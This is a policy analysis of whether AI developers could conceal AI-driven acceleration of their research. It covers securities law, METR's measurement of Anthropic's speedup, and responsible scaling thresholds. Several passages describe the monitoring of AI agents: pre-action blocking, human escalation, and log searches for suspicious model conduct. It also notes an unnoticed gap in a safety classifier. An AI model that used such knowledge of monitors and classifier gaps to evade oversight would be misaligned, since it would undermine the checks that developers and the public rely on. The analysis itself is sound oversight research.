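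| Developer's acceleration | Time hidden | Lead, in months at the old pace | G | Chance of exposure at which hiding stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 2 | 1 year | 12 | $5 billion | 25% |
| Steady at 2 | 2 years | 24 | $10 billion | 50% |
| Rising from 2 to 3 | 1 year | 18 | $8 billion | 40% |
| Rising from 2 to 5 | 2 years | 60 | $28 billion | No chance is high enough |

A 30% chance of exposure within the first year deters the developer with steady acceleration but not the one whose acceleration is rising. After two years of rising acceleration, G is larger than L, so the developer would come out ahead even if it were certain to be caught. Better detection alone would not deter it by then. Deterrence would require a larger penalty, or exposure early enough to stop the lead from growing.

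Real leads may not compound like this. Cotra thinks the reasonable default is that researchers will speed up more and more as models improve, but her third step counteracts this, because some of each gain goes toward making up for discoveries getting harder. Rivals can also speed up on their own or hire people who know the methods away from the leader. The example shows only that a company's incentives can reverse within a year or two while the law and the auditors stay the same.

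### What developers disclosed in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. According to the index, the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Also in September, OpenAI claimed to have an automated research intern, by which it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. In November it published data on its models over time.

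These disclosures are hard to reconcile with simple concealment. A company trying to persuade people that AI contributes little to its research would not publish a rise in its model's share of that research from under 1% to 26% in six months. But neither Claude's share of the research nor the skill of OpenAI's intern measures acceleration. Claude could lead a quarter of the work and barely change the pace if the tasks it took over had not been slowing the research down. The companies also chose what to measure and measured it themselves.

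Anthropic came closer to disclosing its acceleration in its share offering. On November 2 it added a sentence to the risk factors in its S-1. As Rijo reports, Anthropic wrote that its internal estimates and its expectations for future models indicate that it "may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines this roughly as AI doubling the company's overall rate of progress, so a reader who looks up the policy learns that Anthropic thought it was at or near an acceleration of 2.

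The timing suggests several possible motives. METR published its estimate of a twofold speedup three days later, and Anthropic had already reviewed that report for redactions, so it knew that the basic fact was about to come out. This means *p* in the condition above was close to 1, and the company had little left to gain by staying silent. It was also adding its third-quarter accounts in the amendment and may simply have updated the risk factors at the same time. Or the SEC may have asked for the change. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that the agency's staff may ask a company to expand its discussion of risks before an offering, but that not every revision is a response to such a request. Outsiders do not know which of these reasons produced the sentence, and only some of them would lead a company to disclose acceleration that nobody else was about to reveal.

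### How securities law punishes omissions

Anthropic also had a legal reason to mention the threshold. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out one that readers needed to understand the rest correctly. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

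Buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The company cannot avoid liability by showing that it was careful, although its directors and the banks selling the shares can. Damages cannot exceed the offering price, but that limit is high for Anthropic because it and some existing shareholders planned to sell 825 million shares, which at $78 each comes to about $64 billion.

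A developer might describe AI-led research to investors as a strength but omit that it expects to cross a threshold soon where it has promised costly safeguards. Even if every sentence were true, a buyer of its securities who later lost money because those safeguards delayed a product would have a plausible claim. The SEC staff's review gives the company an earlier reason to fill such gaps, because the company can correct its draft before the offering takes effect.

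A company that discloses a risk can still mislead if it describes the risk as a possibility after it has already happened. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California let shareholders pursue such a claim against Alphabet, Google's parent company. They said that after Alphabet discovered a flaw in its Google+ social network, it still described privacy problems as something that could happen. So the words "may imminently meet" matter. Cotra thinks, based on METR's public report and the policy, that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. But she had not seen the unredacted report, and the policy leaves room for judgment about how much of a speedup to attribute to AI. In the statement ETV Bharat printed, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

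One weakness of securities law as a remedy for hidden acceleration is that it compensates investors only for their losses. If the news comes out and the share price rises, people who bought in the offering have no losses to recover. People who sold too early might sue under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against securities fraud. Shareholders did so in the 1988 Supreme Court case *Basic v. Levinson*, after a company denied that it was in merger talks and they sold their shares for too little. But such sellers must show that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly. In 2024 the Supreme Court also held, in *Macquarie v. Moab*, that silence violates the part of the rule that covers misleading statements only if it makes something else the company said misleading.

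Investors therefore have a stronger claim when a company hides the costs and dangers of acceleration than when it hides good news about its speed. But investors may not need to know the same things about those dangers as everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger of its technology in the S-1, and mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly, because it wanted to sound like a normal company. These rules let shareholders sue over a fall in the share price, but give people who never owned shares no way to sue over a risk to their lives.

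The rules also apply unevenly. Anthropic accepted liability under section 11 by choosing to sell shares to the public, whereas OpenAI has postponed its plans to do so. KJZZ reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026 as "ill-advised" because of concerns about AI safety. Rule 10b-5 still applies to what OpenAI tells private investors, but it can tell them in confidence, without its rivals or the public finding out. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is already public, but it has so many other businesses that a change in the pace of research at one laboratory might not be material to its shareholders. A developer that wanted above all to keep its acceleration secret could avoid the strictest rules by staying private.

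### Why openness now may not last

A decisive lead is one that rivals cannot close and that lets a company get most of what it wants without outside help. No developer has shown that it has one. The disclosures of 2026 show how companies that still need investors, customers and staff behave when staying silent would bring them a modest gain.

A decisive lead could shift each part of the condition in favor of concealment. The gain from hiding acceleration would be larger, as in the example. The company would give up less by staying silent, because it could pay for computing power from its own earnings and would no longer need to impress investors. Exposure might also do less damage. Fines matter little to a company whose models everyone depends on, and a government that relied on those models might hesitate to impose them.

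Shareholders may not be able to do much either. According to Anthropic's Amendment No. 3, the company's founders will control a special share carrying 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. A separate trust can choose a majority of the directors. Ordinary investors who feel deceived can sell their shares, but they cannot vote the founders out.

The chance of exposure might also fall if fewer people knew about the acceleration. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, by Mowshowitz's count, and a secret that many of them know is hard to keep. The few dozen people in Kokotajlo's scenario would find it easier to keep.

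Pressure from analysts, outsiders and employees might well still keep Anthropic open. Once a company lists its shares, it must publish accounts every quarter, and analysts will ask about any figure that disappears. If Anthropic updated its index regularly and then stopped, outsiders would suspect that something had changed, and employees who joined because the company was open might object. But US law does not require a public company to disclose every material fact as soon as it learns of it, and securities law does not require Anthropic to keep publishing a voluntary index. Anthropic could stop and give the same reason that McCandlish gave for the redactions.

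A disclosure that went against the company's own interests would be better evidence of how it would behave later. Anthropic could provide some in its promised report, for example by announcing that it had crossed its threshold and was therefore delaying a valuable model. But it would be giving up part of G while G was still small, so we still couldn't be sure what it would do with a much larger lead.

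## Can acceleration be measured well enough to expose a false report?

Showing that a developer has misreported its acceleration requires an estimate good enough to contradict the report. The best estimate so far is METR's for Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its earlier pace, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. An estimate that uncertain can contradict a developer that reports no acceleration from AI, but not one that reports 1.5 times. Part of the problem is that every available measure leaves something out, and the company usually chooses which one to use.

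### What each measure leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. To estimate acceleration, an analyst plots the scores of successive models against time and compares the recent slope with the earlier one. This has the advantage of measuring results, but only on tasks with checkable answers. A developer will look faster than it is if it trains its models on similar tasks, and slower if its models already solve nearly all of the benchmark, because their scores then have little room to rise.

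A change in slope also takes time to detect. Suppose a company's score used to rise by 10 points a year, and any single score could be off by 2 points either way. If the pace doubles, the company gains 5 points in the next three months instead of 2.5. That difference is hardly larger than the error in one score. After a year the difference is 10 points and easy to see, but by then the company has been moving at double speed for a year.

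Counts of what AI produces are quicker to collect. Examples are Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer and its index of the research that Claude leads. Kwa's *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* tries to estimate labor uplift from the code count, though he warns that others at METR disagree with him. A reader's comment shows how much the estimate depends on its assumptions. If half of an engineer's work is not coding, and extra code cannot make up for a shortage of the other half, the engineer has no use for more than twice the old amount of code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much. The count alone cannot show whether the extra code partly makes up for other work, in which case the uplift could well be above 2, or whether much of it is worth little.

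Surveys ask researchers how much AI helps them, but people judge this poorly. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools were making them faster. METR called this a snapshot of early 2025, and AI has improved greatly since, so the trial is poor evidence that AI slows anyone at Anthropic now. It is still good evidence that people can get even the direction of the effect wrong.

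A company also has to reduce the answers to one figure. The forum user wunan, in *wunan's shortform*, discusses an earlier Anthropic survey in which heavy users of AI reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean of more than 3. The company could have quoted either one truthfully. (wunan believed neither, and cited METR's trial as the reason.)

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and objected to its use of a survey. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR said that the survey's answer options were too coarse and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, one answer accounts for five percentage points. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because the conclusion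 was supported by METR's own tests and by the lack of any public sign that the model was automating a key area of research.

So Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but METR considered its evidence inadequate. The public could not have worked this out from the report, because outsiders could see neither Anthropic's internal research tests nor its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the report relied heavily on both.

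Computing power is easier to measure than research, since someone has to pay for it. But it is only an input, and companies can learn very different amounts from the same computing power. Figures for it are most useful for testing whether something other than AI doing the research explains a speedup. For example, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, noted that the length of task AI models can complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post attributed the faster growth to heavier spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. It predicted a slowdown once this took up a sizable part of the computing budget. If so, the trend could speed up for a year or two without AI doing any of the research.

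Progress per unit of computing power comes closest to measuring the research itself. A company can train one small model with last year's methods and another with this year's, then compare how much computing power each needs to reach the same score. But some methods help small models more than large ones, and others help only at a scale too expensive to test twice. The comparison also reveals how good the methods are, which is what the company least wants its rivals to know.

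### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on its assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from the main stages of training, and the computing power used in each. Anthropic also shared its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work and its forecasts for a future model, and METR interviewed researchers who could explain the numbers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and was not given access to them. It controlled its own methods and conclusions.

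The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's plainer version, that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two years.

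According to Brinsa, the interval accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. It also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, because an index has to convert "solved 80% of the tasks" into a position on a scale. Going from 60% to 80% is a larger step if the newly solved tasks are much harder than the old ones. When METR varied this assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

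Scores for Anthropic's unreleased models kept rising at the faster pace, which makes it hard to argue that the company's progress jumped once, with its model Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that one could argue this from the public models alone. METR could place the unreleased models on the timeline by using the day each became available to most of Anthropic's staff. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had published lower estimates in its system cards, the technical documents released with each model.

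| Estimate for Anthropic | Acceleration | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 | thezvi |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Infobae |
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The Indian Express |
| AECI with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 | Brinsa |
| Judgment of most of METR's team, from all the evidence | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) | Brinsa |

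METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. A company can therefore lower the acceleration that outsiders measure, without making a false statement, by holding back its latest models.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

Progress can accelerate for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If Anthropic's training runs kept growing at the same rate as before, they contributed as much to progress as they used to and cannot explain why it sped up. METR had separate figures for each stage of training, so it could test the explanation based on reinforcement learning much better than outsiders could. But a company can also speed up research by buying more machines for experiments, and figures for training alone would not show that.

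METR judged that by October 2026 perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. It called this estimate subjective and very uncertain, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The people doing the work also disagreed about the cause. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that AI had let staff test many ideas they would once have skipped because each could take a day or two of coding. Another thought the biggest cause was probably hiring. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stressed that METR had cited no decisive evidence about the cause.

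Even the figure of 80% needs interpreting. At an acceleration of 2, the company makes one extra year of progress per year. If AI is responsible for 80% of that extra year, AI alone gives an acceleration of 1.8. The same share would give 1.24 if the total were 1.3, and 2.6 if the total were 3. Any rule that counts only acceleration due to AI is therefore subject to uncertainty about AI's share as well as about the total.

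Staff reported the twelvefold gain in productivity in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. According to The Indian Express, it was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The doubling may be more informative than the twelvefold figure itself, since people who exaggerate consistently can still notice a change. But the doubling could also have arisen because different people voted.

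METR listed reasons why its estimate might be wrong in either direction, and uncutnews.ch's German reprint, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes the full list. The estimate could be too high if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, or if the gains on checkable tasks do not carry over to the rest of research. It could be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, because further automation may speed up progress more, and because AECI has sometimes understated how much models' practical effects were growing. METR also found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it was not confident in its final view.

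### What the redactions cost the reader

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

The remaining public evidence is mostly the AECI trend, which is as low as 1.1 in METR's own alternative analyses. Cotra notes that Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause. Readers who doubt the 80% figure therefore have almost nothing to examine.

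METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it as a whole. This makes the loss worse, because ambiguous evidence benefits most from many people examining it, and the public can neither weigh this evidence nor compare it with evidence from other sources. If the evidence had been clear, readers could have taken METR's word for it at little risk.

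If Anthropic later published a lower estimate, METR would need the company's permission to use its best evidence to contradict that estimate in public. The redactions do not show, however, that METR was wrong or that Anthropic was hiding a higher figure.

### From a doubled pace to a labor uplift of ten

Staff say 12 and METR says about 2, and both may be roughly right. Cotra's three-step calculation connects them. For the first step, let *s* be the share of the old rate of progress that came from growth in training compute. If that growth continues unchanged while overall progress doubles, the company's methods must improve faster than before by a factor of

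m = (2 − s) / (1 − s)

*m* is 2.5 if computing power supplied a third of the old progress, and 3 if it supplied half. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Cotra's second step uses square roots because it assumes a Cobb-Douglas model in which labor and computing power for experiments have equal weight. If labor has weight *a* (the power to which the formula raises it) and computing power for experiments grows no faster than it used to, improving methods *m* times as fast takes *m*^(1/*a*) times the labor. An *a* of ½ gives Cotra's 4 to 9, but other weights give very different answers.

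| Speedup needed in methods | Labor's weight two-thirds | Labor's weight one-half (Cotra) | Labor's weight one-third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 8 |
| 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |

Cotra's final figure of about 10, which allows for discoveries getting harder, means it is as if a researcher could think, read and type ten times as fast, living through ten days for every day outside. This is a greater uplift than managing a team of ten would give, because the manager would lose a lot of time to coordination.

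Cotra remarks that the result fits the polls surprisingly well. The fit is weaker support than it looks, because the conclusion is sensitive to the size of the reported uplift, and an emoji poll cannot distinguish an uplift of 6 from one of 12. If we take the same steps backward with equal weights, an uplift of 12 lets a company improve its methods about 3.5 times as fast. Overall progress is then 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast, depending on whether computing power supplied half or a third of the old progress. If the staff were exaggerating by a factor of two and the true uplift was 6, overall progress would be only 1.7 to 2.0 times as fast. All these figures would be somewhat lower if they allowed for discoveries getting harder.

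### Reasons to doubt a large speedup

Cotra's calculation can also support the opposite conclusion. If doubling the pace would take a tenfold uplift, and a tenfold uplift is hard to believe, then perhaps the pace has not doubled, or AI is not the main reason it has. METR thought beforehand that a large acceleration would be surprising, because discoveries get harder and progress depends heavily on computing power. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who helped Cotra with her modeling, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

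A sceptic could accept every number METR published and still think the true acceleration is around 1.3. Anthropic may have started from an unusually slow period, the benchmarks may favor tasks that are easy to train on, and the staff may misjudge their own speed as badly as the developers in the 2025 trial did. None of these errors has to be large. If the old pace was 20% higher than METR's baseline, an estimate of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. If a fifth of that 1.6 does not carry over to research without checkable answers, the estimate falls to about 1.3.

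The best reply to the sceptics is that most of METR's team started out doubtful and changed their minds after seeing internal data. That is some evidence for a high figure, especially since they had no obvious reason to want one. But not all of the team were persuaded, and the public can't see most of what persuaded the rest. A careful outsider in November 2026 could reasonably have believed any figure from about 1.3 to 3.

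### Understating without lying

When an honest interval includes a threshold, a company can sincerely report that it is below the threshold. METR's main estimate of 1.9 has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the doubling that Anthropic's policy treats as a threshold. If the error is roughly bell-shaped on each side of 1.9 on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. A company with this estimate could still truthfully say that its best guess was below 2, much as Anthropic wrote in August that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2".

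The company can also make each choice behind its best guess in its own favor. Suppose a company starts from METR's 1.9. It leaves out unreleased models, which lowers the figure to 1.7. It argues that its old pace was 10% higher than the baseline, which gives about 1.55. Then it credits AI with only 80% of the remaining speedup and reports an acceleration due to AI of about 1.4. An expert could defend every step. A company trying to impress investors could choose the other way at each step and get well above 2.

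An outsider who wants to prove that the company misled people therefore has a better chance by showing that the company did not believe its own figure, since trying to prove the figure wrong will rarely succeed. If management reports an acceleration of 1.4 to a regulator but plans its hiring and next training run around a figure of 2, the two documents together are strong evidence, even if nobody establishes the true acceleration. METR had also read a private version of Anthropic's August report, which is partly why it could say that the report understated the speedup. A company that wanted to avoid such a comparison would make sure that nobody inside wrote down an estimate.

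### Records that would narrow the range

Rules about what a company must record can prevent that, provided the company keeps the records before it knows what they will show. Otherwise, it can wait to see the results and then choose the most convenient baseline.

The company would first write a plan for measuring acceleration, specifying the benchmarks, the baseline period, the assumption about task difficulty, which models count, and which number to compare with the threshold. For instance, a company might have to treat the threshold as crossed once it sees a 25% chance that this has happened. Under that rule, the 40% chance above would be enough, and an estimate of 1.9 would no longer be a reason to wait.

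A dated register of models would deal with the gap between 1.7 and 1.9. It would list when each model finished training, when most staff got access to it and how it scored on benchmarks, including models the company never releases. Accounts of computing power would show how much went to each stage of training, to experiments and to running AI agents, so that an assessor could separate the effect of AI from the effect of more machines. Every few months, the company could also repeat the comparison of last year's training methods with this year's, keeping the scale fixed.

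Staff surveys would be more useful if the company asked enough people the same questions each time and kept their individual answers. In May, METR recommended larger samples, different framing and finer answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that might give earlier warning. Finally, the company would regularly record its best estimate of acceleration, with a range and a forecast for the next model. Forecasts are hard to fake for long because if a company deliberately forecasts slow progress, its forecasts will repeatedly be too low.

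These records would limit discretion more than they would reduce error. The scores would still be uncertain, and assessors would still disagree about how much of the speedup comes from AI. The most direct way to settle that disagreement is a trial in which a company picks a small share of research tasks at random, has staff do them without AI, and compares the times. METR ran this kind of trial in 2025 and considered it promising as an early warning.

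Such a trial adds more work as AI becomes more useful. If AI makes researchers twice as fast, doing 2% of tasks without it adds about 2% to the total work. If it makes them ten times as fast, the same trial adds 18%. A company in a close race would be reluctant to accept that much extra work, so the trial is easiest to start while the uplift is still small.

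## Usage policies that a company writes and enforces itself

Good records of acceleration matter only if a high figure triggers a response, and at present the company's own policy mostly determines that response. Management writes the policy, judges whether the company has complied and can propose changes to it. A developer that gains from concealment therefore has more control over this form of oversight than over any other.

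### What a usage policy specifies

An internal usage policy sets out which staff and AI agents may use a model and for what work. It also specifies which systems an agent may reach, which actions need a person's approval, what the company logs, and who can grant exceptions. Suppose an engineer wants an agent to test changes to the next model's training code overnight. A strict policy might let the agent read the code and start small experiments, but require a named manager to approve a large training run. The company would keep a dated record of the request, the model and everything the agent did. Once models passed a threshold, more actions would need approval.

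Anthropic has given figures for some of its controls. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's main internal platform in August 2026. A monitoring system checked each action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, which implies over 20,000 were blocked. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterward and sent about 50 urgent cases a week to human reviewers.

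A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the rules allow nearly everything. The rules are meant to catch harmful actions, so a company could enforce them perfectly while its agents doubled the pace of research. A usage policy therefore needs a separate rule for acceleration.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has such a rule in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 8, 2026. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress has dramatically accelerated, which Anthropic breaks down into two conditions:

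1. The company observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at double the fastest rate it sustained before AI gave such help. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models.
2. It is plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

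In Anthropic's example, a company whose effective computing power (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) normally grows 9-fold in a year would need about 81-fold growth, because the gains compound.

The first condition is stricter than it looks, because it sets two baselines and progress must be double both. If *E* is the pace the company would expect without AI's help and *F* is its fastest earlier pace, the actual pace must be at least

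2 × max(*E*, *F*)

The invented cases below set *F* at 1.

| Case | Expected pace without AI | Actual pace | Pace needed | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research is as hard as before | 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Discoveries have become harder | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 | No |
| The company has hired many more researchers | 1.3 | 2 | 2.6 | No |

When discoveries become harder, AI can double the company's pace without meeting the condition. In the hiring case, the company makes two years of progress in one and still does not meet it. A company that wanted to avoid meeting the condition could therefore argue that it would have sped up anyway.

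Other parts of the definition favor an early declaration. Anthropic needs only to expect a doubling, without having measured one, and to find it plausible that AI is responsible. An executive who took these words at face value might declare the threshold met while the evidence was still quite uncertain.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set different thresholds from Anthropic's. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set its "High" level for self-improvement at a model that helps every researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. One way to reach the "Critical" level was for a model to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI said it would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A company with an acceleration of 3 could have crossed Anthropic's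 threshold and still been well short of OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 had a level for AI that had "substantially" accelerated progress compared with historical rates, which leaves even more room for judgment than Anthropic's doubling. The company also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reached its levels for AI research. The differences between these thresholds make it hard for outsiders to compare one company's declaration with another's.

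### Who declares it, and what follows

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate trust that can choose most of the directors. The board and the trust must approve a risk report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger competitors already create.

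In the comments on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum discussion of the 2024 version, one person objected that a chief executive has a huge incentive to decide to deploy. Another replied that the executive's role was only to accept or reject a written case that the model had not crossed a threshold. A written case makes the decision easier to criticize later, but an executive with a conflict of interest still makes it.

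Crossing the threshold places limited obligations on Anthropic, the firmest of which is outside review. If a risk report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold, and the public version omits information important for judging the risk, the company must give a nearly unredacted version to at least one outside reviewer. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days.

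Anthropic also plans to carry out ambitious security projects, test its models' behavior more systematically, and log all critical AI development, using AI to search the logs for suspicious conduct by people or models. But it describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals, not hard commitments. Only its recommendations for the whole industry include protection against the best-resourced attackers and controls on internal use strong enough to bind even the chief executive, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations alone.

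Anthropic has to do so little once it meets the threshold that it has less incentive to hide that fact than it would under a policy that required it to stop. But for the same reason, an honest declaration may change little about how the company uses its models.

The policy does require delay in some circumstances. One is when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models have contained the risk and it needs the delay to match their safety.

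Both duties depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals, and the company concedes that it will often know too little to tell whether the duties apply. One developer's secrecy can therefore weaken another's policy. If OpenAI hid its acceleration, Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that OpenAI was far behind, so its duty to delay as the leader would not apply. It would also be harder to show that OpenAI was being careful. A company that wanted to avoid a delay would have little reason to investigate further.

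### What Anthropic said during 2026

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low in its August risk report, but with less confidence than before. Its models had begun to score near the maximum on its best task-based tests, so the tests could no longer measure how far a model was from automating research. The company had to rely more on judgment as it approached the threshold.

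Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarized the company's position: AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. This describes the present pace, but the threshold also covers a doubling that the company expects. Anthropic had another reason to look ahead. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the same document revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

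The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the speedup at 1.5 or more, which left open whether it had reached 2. In early November, McCandlish said the company's own analysis would come within weeks, along with new safety and security measures. By then, Anthropic had warned investors that it might imminently meet the threshold, and METR had published its report.

In *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, reports that Anthropic declared the threshold crossed in its latest share-offering document, citing both its current pace and what it expects from its next models. If she is right, this came about three months after Anthropic said it had not yet crossed the threshold. She reports that the company has said only that it is evaluating the implications, not what it will do in response.

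Both an honest company whose research was speeding up and a company that had known in August and waited could have made these statements. METR's view that the July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold somewhat supports the second possibility, but "plausible" is a weaker claim than "probable". The best evidence would be what Amodei and McCandlish expected in July, when they were preparing the report.

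### How a policy can fail without anyone breaking it

The policy's timetable allows long reporting delays even if nobody lies. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each describes the company as of a date up to 30 days earlier. In its review of the August report, METR assessed the models as of July 15, 30 days before publication. If a model had crossed the threshold on July 16, the next regular report might not have been due until the middle of February 2027, seven months later. At an acceleration of 2, the company would by then have made as much progress as it used to make in 14 months.

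Anthropic's own rules require it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analyzed. This should shorten the delay, but the 30 days start only when the company makes that determination. Management can therefore postpone the deadline by ordering another round of tests or leaving the question off a meeting's agenda.

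A narrow reading of the definition can have the same effect, particularly where experts disagree. Rodriguez cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who treats Claude Mythos as a one-off jump from a much larger training run and estimates an acceleration of about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the benchmark trend was not METR's main reason for its conclusion. A company could adopt Ord's figure in good faith or because it is below 2.

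Anthropic can also revise the policy before it applies. In earlier versions, it promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The 2025 version, for example, allowed Anthropic to deploy or store a model past a threshold only with the required safeguards in place. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy, dropping the general pledge and keeping only the conditional duties to delay. It explained that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen.

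This argument has some force, because a pledge that a company would abandon under pressure falsely reassures the public, and Anthropic may be more likely to keep a promise that takes its rivals into account. But people wanted the pledge because it would bind the company when stopping was expensive. If management can withdraw a rule as that moment approaches, the company can avoid being bound without ever breaking the rule.

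The threshold for automated research has changed several times too. In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic defined it as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher or to dramatically accelerate "effective scaling". The company split these into separate levels in March 2025, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and changed how it would apply the threshold in April. In July it decided that AI greatly speeding up research would not count if the overall pace stays constant or slows.

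The July change makes sense if the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, as Anthropic says it intended. It makes less sense as a security rule, because someone who stole the model could use it to speed up their own research just as much, even if Anthropic's progress was slowing for other reasons. Anthropic said that discussion had raised further issues with the definition, and it published the change with its reasons, which is not what one would expect from a company trying to hide something. But the timing was awkward, because the revision took effect a week before the July 15 date of METR's assessment, when Anthropic was about to report on the threshold it was redefining.

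Policies also fail through ordinary mistakes. The security blogger writes that the August report disclosed a gap in one of Anthropic's safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, and that the company had failed to notice it for eleven months. The public was misinformed about the safeguard without anyone having to hide the gap. Anthropic deserves some credit for later admitting it. Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he credits the company with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. His credit is conditional on the company not quietly leaving out the worst.

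### When a company stops using its own model

Internal safety rules can also constrain a company when they slow it down. In 2026 OpenAI paused internal use of a long-horizon model, one built to work on a task for a long time with little supervision. Such a model is most valuable to a company's own researchers, so pausing it means giving up some acceleration.

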